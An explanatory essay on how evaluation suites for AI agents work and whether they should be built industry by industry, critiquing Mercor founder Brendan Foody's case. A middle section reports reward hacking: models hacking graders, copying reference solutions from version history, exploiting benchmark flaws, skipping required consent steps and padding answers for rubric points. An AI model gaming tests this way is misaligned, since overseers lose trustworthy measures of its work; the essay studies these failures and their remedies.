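# Why evaluation suites for AI agents must be built industry by industry, and which tasks to start with

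## What an evaluation suite for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes actions to reach a goal. The model reads a request, chooses an action (such as looking up a record, running code or sending a message), reads the result, and chooses again until it judges that the job is finished. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare reports. Before giving an agent real cases, developers test it with an evaluation suite, which is a set of tasks, with environments and graders, meant to measure how well an agent does one kind of work. People usually call a suite a benchmark when its makers publish it so that others can compare models on it.

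Some people who build evaluation suites for AI agents think general benchmarks can't show whether an agent does a particular job well. They want a separate suite for each industry, written with people who work in it. They would start with work whose cases are similar, such as customer support, and then move to work whose cases vary more. Software engineering is the hardest for them to evaluate, because tests can check whether code runs but not whether anyone should have built it. Whether they are right depends largely on what a suite can measure.

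Testing a language model used to mean giving it multiple-choice questions and scoring the share it answered correctly. A wrong answer did no damage and didn't affect the next question. An agent's mistakes can carry over into its later steps. If it refunds the wrong order at its fourth step, for example, the customer's account is already wrong when it starts the fifth. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the change as a move from checking an output to measuring behaviour, where the tester has to determine whether the system acted correctly over many steps, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

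### A refund request, from start to score

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop for refunds on a lamp and a kettle from the same order. The shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, except on clearance items, and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and get a clear yes before paying anything out. The lamp qualifies but the kettle was on clearance, so the agent should refund only the lamp and send a message that gives the amount and explains why it refused the kettle.

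The task consists of the request, the policy and the conditions for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends writing the task so that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. If the policy never defines "clearance", the experts won't agree, and the agent's result will depend on whether it happens to guess the intended meaning.

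The environment consists of the files, applications and simulated people the agent works with. Here it includes a copy of the shop's database filled with made-up orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a second language model that plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early suite built this way, with retail and airline tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 507 tasks in five lines of business. Its simulated customer opens with a fixed message, holds back other facts until the agent asks for them, and can't see the database. The simulated customer can also make errors. When Li and colleagues had two models audit 19,390 of its replies, the models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled.

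The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It passes along the model's tool calls, returns the results, enforces limits and records what happened. In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a benchmark of professional work, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same harness: a fresh, isolated Linux machine, four tools (run code, view an image, search the web, hand in the work), and at most 250 turns and eight hours. A different harness can produce a different score, so a result always reflects both the model and the harness. The machine should be fresh because leftovers from earlier attempts can also affect the score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading traces of earlier attempts in a project's version history. In the shop, a refund left over from the last attempt would make it look as if the refund for the lamp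 had already been paid.

Each attempt leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps. In a good one, the agent might look up the customer, ask for the email address on the account, read the order, search the policy, propose refunding the lamp, wait for a yes, issue the refund, and write the closing message. The trajectory differs from the outcome, since an agent can write that the money is on its way when the database holds no refund. Such mismatches are common. Across twelve models, Li and colleagues counted 79,853 failed attempts, and in 81% of them the agent had changed something in the database and then ended the conversation cleanly. Anyone judging by the last message, or by whether the agent had called a tool that writes to the database, would have passed most of those.

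The grader scores the attempt. For the refund, it compares the final database with the correct one (one refund, right amount, right card, no other changes) and checks that the message states the amount and the reason. Li and colleagues fail an attempt if any check fails. Anthropic recommends partial credit on tasks with several components, reasoning that an agent that verifies the customer but gets the refund wrong is still better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit gives a developer more information about progress, but it can go to an attempt that leaves the customer without the correct refund.

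If the customer had asked only about the kettle, the correct final database would be identical to the starting one, and an agent that did nothing would match it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks in τ-bench, some of which involve requests that the agent should turn down. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than a real agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Zhu and colleagues conclude from such cases that a suite must meet two conditions. An agent should be able to pass a task if and only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), and a passing grade should mean that the agent did the task (outcome validity). In the kettle example, the silent agent fails only because the suite also checks its message.

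### Programs, models and experts as graders

A program costs far less to run than any other grader. It grades the same result the same way every time, and it can check every row of a database, so it catches the stray second refund that a human reader would miss. It misses whatever its author didn't think of or couldn't write as a rule. The grader in τ-bench searches the text of the agent's messages for required figures, such as the refund amount. It can't check whether the agent got the customer's explicit consent first, as Yao and colleagues concede. Li and colleagues check only the database for 477 of their 507 tasks, so an agent that makes the right refund passes even if it then misreports the refund to the customer.

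Grading programs also fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the same model first scored 42%. One of the graders rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and the harness was too restrictive. After these problems were fixed, the model scored 95%.

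A language model with a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, can judge things that rules can't express, such as whether the message explained the refusal clearly or showed some sympathy. It costs more than a program and less than a person, and its verdict may change from one run to the next. Its reliability seems to depend mostly on how much the rubric leaves open. The rubrics in MKA average 71 criteria per task, and each criterion states the expected value or property. On a sample weighted towards factual and structural criteria, the grading model agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. In open-ended legal work, *LexRubric* (2026) found agreement of about 79% between its grading model and three legal experts. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, left still more open by having graders choose between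 whole pieces of work. Its automated grader matched the experts 66% of the time, while the experts matched each other only 71% of the time. These figures come from different grading models and different measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but it is plausible that agreement falls as grading is left more open.

Models also judge long material less accurately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave models one criterion at a time and asked whether a piece of work met it. The best score was 94.7% on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 89.4% on the trajectories of coding agents, which averaged 49,000. A criterion such as "asked for consent before paying out" is one of the harder ones to check, because the evidence may be anywhere in the trajectory.

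*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven model graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. All seven gave lower marks than the assistants on average, by 6 to 48 points. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points too low on average, but its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74. A model grader may therefore rank results sensibly even though its absolute marks mean little until someone calibrates them against human marks.

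Human experts can notice faults that no one wrote into the rubric, so their judgments are used to check the other graders. But experts are slow and usually expensive. In GDPval, a single comparison took an expert over an hour. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours of skilled labour to settle 2,458 yes-or-no questions, and two independent groups of annotators still agreed on only 90% of them. That is too much work to repeat every time a developer changes a line of the agent's instructions. Anthropic advises using programs wherever they are adequate, models where they aren't, and people sparingly, to check the models' grading. For the refund, a program would check the database, a model would grade the message against a rubric, and a support manager would occasionally review a sample of both.

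### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can handle the refund correctly today and botch it tomorrow. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and they summarise the results in two quite different ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so:

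pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the plain success rate, also written pass@1. They diverge quickly as k increases. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%, but a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The formulas apply to a single task. To score a suite, one has to calculate the figure for each task and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose an agent always passes nine tasks in a suite of ten and never passes the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but so are its pass@8 and pass^8. Real agents fall somewhere between the two patterns. Li and colleagues gave each agent twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and never passed 106. Kimi-K3, an open model from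 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed only 68 every time and never passed 31. Their single-attempt success rates, 66.5% and 57.4%, reveal little of this difference in consistency.

In practice, evaluators don't know p, only how many attempts the agent passed, say nine out of ten. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it by counting. There are 45 ways to pick eight of those ten attempts, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Plugging 0.9 into the formula gives 43% instead. Milletarì and Kundu show that this second method overestimates pass^k on average, so two published figures may not be comparable unless both used the same method.

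Repeating each task more times does not make up for having too few tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that the standard error of the average score (its typical margin of chance error) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. More attempts help measure how consistently the agent performs on the tasks in the suite, but provide no information about its performance on tasks left out.

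A business that relies on an agent should care about pass^k. The customer with the lamp gets one attempt, nobody picks the best of eight, and a second attempt would start in a database that the first has already changed. pass@k suits work where trying again is easy and something dependable picks the winner, as when a programmer runs eight candidate fixes against a set of tests and keeps one that passes. pass^k is best read next to the plain success rate. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests spread evenly over ten kinds. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every kind, while the second always fails on one kind and never on the rest. Both get about 100 requests wrong, but the business can send the second agent's failing kind to a person and leave the others to the agent, whereas it has to check all 1,000 of the first agent's results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards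 a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as a quality separate from average success, and they find that more capable agents aren't always correspondingly more reliable.

### The same grader as a teacher

A task with a grader can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The refund task could be used this way without changes, with the grader's verdict as the reward. Grader mistakes can do more harm in training than in testing, because the model may be rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which made eight attempts at a time on tasks from a pool of 187, all separate from the 507 test tasks. They left out tasks that the model nearly always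 failed or nearly always passed, since eight identical verdicts give the algorithm nothing to compare. On the test tasks, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found that its pass@20 had hardly changed while its pass^k had risen, which means that training had mostly made it more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

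## The argument for a separate suite in each industry

If a grader can train an agent as well as test it, people who write good graders can sell them to AI developers. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, bankers and other experts to write tasks and rubrics, and sells the results to those developers. He has argued for industry-specific suites in two essays, *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025) and *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025). He developed the argument further in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler), and in a 2026 talk put online by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

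Mercor benefits if people accept the argument. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Foody's statements show what the position is but aren't independent evidence that it is right, so the evidence has to come mostly from other people, a few of whom also sell evaluations.

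Foody never sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on anything that someone can grade, so what developers lack is graders.
2. Academic tests don't measure the results that customers pay for.
3. Good work means different things in different industries, and much of what practitioners know about it is only in their heads.
4. A model can't reliably grade work at the edge of its own ability.
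5. Therefore experts have to write the evaluations, industry by industry.

The claims about reinforcement learning and about models grading themselves are reasons to pay experts to write graders, and the claims about customers and practitioners are reasons not to use the same graders for everyone. The conclusion also assumes that ability doesn't transfer between industries well enough for one suite to cover several.

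### Whether training can raise any score

In June 2025 Foody wrote that reinforcement learning was becoming so effective that models would be able to saturate any evaluation, meaning they would score too high for it to separate the best of them. As an example, he later told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor had trained an open model, GLM-4.7, on 1,800 tasks from one of its own suites, using about $500,000 of computing, and that the model's score on corporate law had risen from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is a big gain for the money, but 26.6% is far from saturation. Foody didn't mention whether Mercor tested the model on tasks held back from training, which matters because a model can memorise what it trains on.

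A grader alone isn't enough to get such a gain, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails. As a rule of thumb, Foody looks for tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but gets right once or twice in sixteen. If all sixteen go wrong, he said, it's "sort of hopeless". Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments, and heard much the same. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The claim should therefore be only that reinforcement learning can raise the score on work that someone can grade and that the model already gets right occasionally.

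Even then, a score can go up while the work stays the same or gets worse.

### Scores that rise without the work improving

This can happen when the agent exploits the grader, which developers call reward hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model hacked the grader in 30.4% of its attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because the first benchmark let agents see the scoring function.

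Luo and colleagues, who work at Mercor's competitor Scale AI, then checked 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks for cheating. On SWE-Bench Pro, a suite of software tasks, they took 49 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 had passed. Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of them and Fable 5 on 73%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents most often cheated by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. In the newest models, the rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer of the tasks than Fable 5 had, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Their scores alone would make the newer model look worse. The settings differed between runs, so the exact trend is uncertain, and Luo and colleagues checked their method against human labels on only 39 attempts.

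Other benchmarks have flaws too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to look for flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. The agents found exploits that earned near-perfect scores on most of the ten without solving a single task. An agent can also get the right result while breaking the required procedure, for example by paying a refund without asking for consent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that 27% to 78% of agents' reported successes involved such violations.

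Benchmark questions and answers sometimes leak into a model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. Some of the models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for the leaked examples, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. The risk of leaks counts somewhat in favour of industry suites. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of how benchmarks lose their value, argues that hard items written by specialists are less likely to leak than easy ones, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

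The most troubling case for industry suites comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions while a second model scored each answer by adding up points from a rubric. On detailed rubrics of the usual kind, the trained model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points, with no leak or software flaw involved. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

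Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. Awarding points only when a whole group of related criteria was met recovered about a third of the loss, and the best version of this method scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model. A model did all the judging, and the training rubrics came from a dataset of model-written criteria, so Foody could answer that experts' rubrics would hold up better. Perhaps they would, but if a grader only adds up points, an agent can make up for missing an essential requirement by earning points elsewhere, whoever wrote the criteria.

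Some remedies work quite well. One is to keep some tasks or criteria out of training. Without the physicians' criteria, the medical model would have looked like an improvement. Another is to read the trajectories. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a suite of long engineering tasks, models read every attempt and people checked each counted exploit by hand. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a similar audit of an office agent in training, which found four confirmed hacks in 4,352 trajectories, all on the same task. Its developers also put the grading files on the machine only after the agent had finished. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that at Mercor, models and people review about ten scored attempts to see whether the scores match the task's purpose.

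Suite builders can also repair the holes. Wang and colleagues cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, and it gives scores on patched versions. A single patch may not be enough, though. After Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a reference solution, agents could sometimes reach it by another, so the researchers had to run and audit new attempts after each repair.

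So training can raise many scores, but developers are short of graders that still track the quality of the work after a model has trained against them. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the main mark of a good environment. One founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and controlling quality is, which suggests that expert knowledge is only part of what is scarce.

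### What customers want and what practitioners know

On Conversations with Tyler, Foody called GPQA, a test of PhD-level reasoning, and the International Mathematical Olympiad "wholly disconnected" from what customers care about, such as a diagnosis, a legal draft or the analysis of a company's finances. In his September 2025 essay, he set a higher standard by asking whether the tax filing minimised the client's liability, whether the medical advice improved the patient's health, and whether the students learned anything from the lesson plan.

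An industry suite doesn't usually answer those questions either. A rubric records what a doctor thinks good advice contains, but finding out whether patients recover takes a study of patients. GDPval and Mercor's APEX are closer to paid work than an olympiad problem is, but they are still proxies. Cowen asked Foody how far APEX scores measured economic value and how far they measured performance on the test. Foody replied that Mercor surveys experts about how they spend their working hours and uses time as its best proxy for value. He also granted that GPT-5's score of 64% would mean something different for a first legal draft than it would in medicine, where nobody can accept a 30% failure rate.

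The complaint about academic tests was also more accurate in 2025 than in 2026. Barber and Denain found that developers were buying more and more tasks that imitate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Foody still sees a large gap in evaluations of work that involves other people. When he asks people what share of their tasks requires dealing with others, most say 60% or 70%, and he guesses that about 1% of evaluations measure it. These are rough figures from conversation, but the gap would matter unless it were much smaller than he thinks.

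Foody's main example of practitioners' knowledge is law. He told Cowen that in many areas of law, nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem, so a model can't learn it from text. *RubricRAG* (2026) offers some support for this from medicine. It compares model-written rubrics for health questions with human-written ones. The models caught some of the general intent but missed the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria.

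Foody's latest statement extends this argument but causes a problem for his conclusion. He now writes that professional work depends on knowing both how a task is done and how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and quality bar. An agent that lacks either will fail, so a suite for retail won't be enough for any one shop. In the refund example, an expert couldn't know from retail experience alone that this shop excludes clearance items. By the same reasoning, each company or each occupation needs its own suite (Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States), and building suites by industry is a compromise between writing one suite and writing thousands.

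### How well models write rubrics

Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a developer who wants to improve Fable can't rely on it to write the criteria for its own mistakes. Fable might get half of them right and half wrong, which he said is too much noise for training to work. He compared this to asking people to grade their own homework, and said that measuring what a model can't do takes humans "almost definitionally".

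That goes too far, since checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. Foody himself makes exceptions for some code, for mathematics, where an answer can be compared with the right one, and for computer security, where one agent can attack a system while another defends it. He also accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. These exceptions are broad, and they include the mathematics and coding tasks that developers first used for this kind of training.

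For legal memos and slide decks, the argument rests on evidence that models are worse at deciding what belongs in a rubric than at applying one. The results from Google DeepMind's benchmark suggested that models are already fairly good at applying a detailed rubric written by an expert. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen so that the worse answer looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident. Models that judged the answers with their own rubrics picked the one people preferred about 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. With human-written rubrics, accuracy was 27 points higher. People wrote those rubrics from the instructions alone, without seeing the answers. They noticed, for example, that a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks. Using more computation on the models' rubrics brought little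 improvement.

Automatic methods had improved somewhat by October 2026. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task. Their system kept the draft that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's, added criteria for anything it had missed, and removed misleading ones. They then ranked answers from eight models twice, once by the finished rubric and once by an expert's. Across four benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This was better than any other automatic method they tried, but it is still only moderate agreement. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't agree perfectly either, so the fair target is below 1. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result, and they say the method still saves an enormous amount of time. They work at Handshake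 AI, which, like Mercor, sells experts' work and would benefit if people followed this advice.

Some of the eight models were newer and stronger than GPT-5.1, so its rubrics seem to have contained at least some information about work beyond its own level. Other results are stronger evidence against Foody's claim. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples produced by a larger model. When a third model revised its writing to fit those rubrics, it scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 when it used rubrics curated by people. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a small agent that wrote and applied its own rubrics during training. It succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, compared with 73.1% when the much larger model Kimi wrote and applied the rubrics. After the agent also trained its rubric-writing on verified outcomes, it reached 74.8%.

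That last gain depended on verified outcomes, which a legal memo lacks. The writing result also calls for caution, because *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current systems fail to judge expert human writing properly. It warns that if a grader scores machine prose higher, training against that grader will produce more machine prose. Its remedy is to take passages by expert writers, have a model write competing versions, and learn rubrics that score the experts' passages higher. Experts still set the standard, but through work they have already done, so nobody has to pay them to write a rubric.

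For now, models can do much of the drafting, but experts still need to make the final judgment wherever no program can check the result. That supports a smaller role for experts than Foody describes, and that role could shrink further.

### A hundred people looking for mistakes

Foody argues that experts won't run out of things to teach agents. In September 2025 he described a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading agent made while using a tool, and wrote rubrics for what they found. At first everyone could stump the agent easily, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and moved to tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

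The story shows how quickly a test can become too easy, so anyone planning a suite should probably expect to replace the tasks within a year. It also shows that an agent that can do nearly all the tasks in a set may still be a long way from doing the job, since this one failed as soon as it was given a longer version of the work.

The story can't show much beyond that. Foody doesn't name the agent or the field, or say how hard people tried. The agent may have improved because a developer trained it on the team's rubrics, or because a better model came out in the meantime. Mercor changed the tools and the length of the tasks together, so we can't tell which change brought the mistakes back. We also don't know whether a customer would have cared about the mistakes. And the story offers little support for building suites by industry, because the agent failed the second time on longer tasks with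 more tools, which a general benchmark can also include.

Foody expects to repeat the move. In the 2026 talk, he said the next tasks would have to take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate he mentions for experts, paying a person to work through one 100-hour task would cost $15,000, more than the $10,000 he gave as the top of Mercor's price range.

### Turning a repeated cost into a fixed one

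Foody bases his economic case on a comparison with taxes. People and businesses pay for tax filing millions of times. Foody argues that teaching a model to file taxes is a one-time expense, after which the model can use the knowledge an unlimited number of times. On Conversations with Tyler, he applied this to customer support. Instead of answering tickets all day, a support worker would find a mistake the agent makes and turn it into a training environment, after which the agent could handle that problem every time it came up.

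Whether this pays depends on how often the work recurs and how reliable the agent becomes. Let F be the cost of building the suite and training on it, c the cost of having a person do one case, a the cost of running the agent on it, r the cost of checking the result, and p the agent's success rate. If a person redoes every case the agent gets wrong, then:

saving per case = p × c − a − r

cases needed to break even = F ÷ (p × c − a − r)

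Foody quoted $2,000 as a price for one legal task. At that price, 1,800 tasks and $500,000 of computing cost $4.1 million. Suppose that a case costs $1,500 when a person does it, and that an agent's attempt costs $50 to run and $300 to check (the last two figures are invented). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves $1,000 a case and recovers the $4.1 million after 4,100 cases. One that succeeds 26.6% of the time, like Mercor's trained model on corporate law, saves $49 a case, so it takes about 84,000 cases to recover the money and would never recover it if checking cost $50 more per case.

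The cost is also less fixed than the tax example suggests. Copies of software come closest to a one-time purchase. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts a replica of a website at about $20,000, and Barber and Denain heard figures of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Tasks have to be replaced sooner. Mechanize, another seller of environments, says that a typical training run uses a task perhaps a couple of times. Graders need repairs as agents find new flaws in them, which is why Luo and colleagues describe the validity of a benchmark as a maintenance problem. When tax law changes, a suite that still uses last year's rules will mark a correct return as wrong. Mercor's own project needed new tasks after six months. A suite therefore replaces a cost per case with a cost per year, which can still save a lot of money when there are millions of cases.

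In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) doubts the value of investing in training environments. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, there is no point in building skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, human-like AI isn't close. If models do soon learn this way, much of the money now going into training environments will have bought very little. Companies would still want to test whether an agent had learned its job properly, though.

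### Suites as training targets

Publishing a good accounting suite also gives every developer a way to make models better at accounting. Ravi, writing on a personal blog, describes a benchmark as an organised complaint about what models can't do, which gives developers a reason to fix it. For people who think AI capabilities are already growing too fast, this is a drawback of every new suite, even one that is useful to its industry.

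Foody sees it as the purpose. He told Cowen it was amazing how fast researchers improve on a good test once they have one. Demand seems to support his view, since an employee at one startup told Barber and Denain that customers want environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

It is hard to say how much any one suite speeds up progress in capabilities. Developers have their own teams building environments, so an expert who refuses to write an accounting suite may only delay it. Spending on environments is also small next to spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But these points matter less if Foody is right that the bottleneck for developers is a lack of graders. Each new suite would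 then remove part of that bottleneck, and the worry about capabilities would be as strong as the commercial case.

A suite that developers train on is also a poor measure of their agents. Mercor publishes leaderboards and sells training tasks. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that customers want to top a given leaderboard, and that Mercor bases its price per task on what that is worth to them. This is not improper, and Foody says separate teams handle the data that Mercor builds for a single customer. Still, a business choosing an agent would be unwise to rely on a leaderboard whose owner sells training tasks for it.

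It could write a private suite from its own past cases and never show the tasks to developers. That would give it a cleaner measurement and give developers no target to train toward, but it would forgo the training gains that were supposed to justify building the suite. Using some tasks for training and keeping the rest secret would preserve part of both benefits for as long as the secret tasks don't leak.

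## How an industry suite is built and where the industry's boundary lies

Anyone who builds an industry suite, whether a seller like Mercor or a company testing its own agent, has to turn a job into a list of tasks. A small suite for corporate lawyers, who handle company sales, financing and commercial contracts, illustrates the steps. Its details, including the time shares, are invented.

### From working hours to tasks

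The builder starts by finding out how corporate lawyers spend their time. This is fairly easy at law firms, because lawyers record their hours to bill clients. In most other jobs, the builder would have to ask people to keep a diary for a week or two. The builder then divides the work into types and gives each type tasks in proportion to the hours spent on it.

| Kind of work | Share of time (invented) | Tasks out of 60 | Tasks out of 60 without calls and meetings |
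|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and marking up contracts | 30% | 18 | 24 |
| Checking a company's documents before a client buys it | 20% | 12 | 16 |
| Drafting agreements | 15% | 9 | 12 |
| Writing research memos | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| Calls, negotiations and meetings | 25% | 15 | 0 |

The last column shows the suite after a builder drops the work that is hardest to simulate. It still has 60 tasks, and people would still call it a suite for corporate lawyers, but it now covers three quarters of the job. An agent that passes 80% of the paperwork but would pass only 20% of the calls scores 80% on this suite and would score 65% on the full suite.

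Hours are a sensible weight, though not the only one. A lawyer may spend only an hour a month on filing deadlines, but missing one may do more damage than botching a memo. The builder may therefore want to add a few rare tasks where mistakes do serious harm, and report them separately. The best-known suites don't sample tasks in proportion to hours or any other measure. *GDPval* has 30 tasks for every occupation it covers, so its average score gives a concierge the same weight as a software developer. *APEX-Agents*, a suite from Mercor (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), splits 480 tasks equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

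Within each kind of work, the builder should pick cases at random from the past year's files, because lawyers who choose their own examples will probably pick the memorable ones. How many cases each kind needs depends on how much the cases vary. Real cases are confidential, so someone has to replace the names, dates and sums. The replacements must be consistent across every file, or the agent will run into contradictions that the original case didn't have.

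Each task also needs a workplace. For a contract review, that might be the draft agreement, the client's term sheet, three earlier drafts, the emails between the two sides, and a hundred unrelated files. The unrelated files belong there because finding the right document is part of the work. Vidgen and colleagues set their tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, which they call worlds, each built around a realistic project such as a week-long consulting engagement. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, a description of the suite by a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the average world has over 160 files. Agents can use documents, spreadsheets, email, chat, a calendar and code, but not web search, because its results would change between runs. Fourteen or fifteen tasks share each world, so a new one doesn't have to be built for every task.

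Then a lawyer writes the rubric. Suppose the client is buying a company, and the term sheet caps the seller's liability at 20% of the price but the draft agreement caps it at 10%. The rubric might require the agent to correct the cap, to flag a clause that lets the company's biggest supplier end its contract after a change of owner, and to leave unchanged the clauses that both sides have already agreed. A second lawyer should try the task using only the files. If that lawyer has to ask the first for a missing fact, the agent would have needed it too. In GDPval, a reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete each task with the context provided.

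Next, two or more lawyers independently grade the same sample of work, and the builder compares the model grader's grades with theirs. The sample should include good work, because a builder who checks the grader only on poor drafts will overestimate its reliability. In GDPval, the experts agreed most often with each other, and the automated grader agreed most often with the experts, on work by the weaker models, which was easier to tell from a professional's. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, also agreed less often with the experts on work by OpenAI's own strong models, so it seems wise to use a grader from a different model family than the models being tested.

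Finally, the builder holds some tasks back. Holding back whole worlds is safer than holding back single tasks, because training on one task in a world also exposes a model to the files for the others. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 of theirs, with rubrics and reference answers, so anyone can check the suite or train on it.

### GDPval and the scores of late 2026

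GDPval applies much of this procedure to a large part of the US economy at once. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. It counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance, as not requiring physical work. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44, including lawyers, pharmacists, film editors and police supervisors.

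The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work the professional produced in response, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

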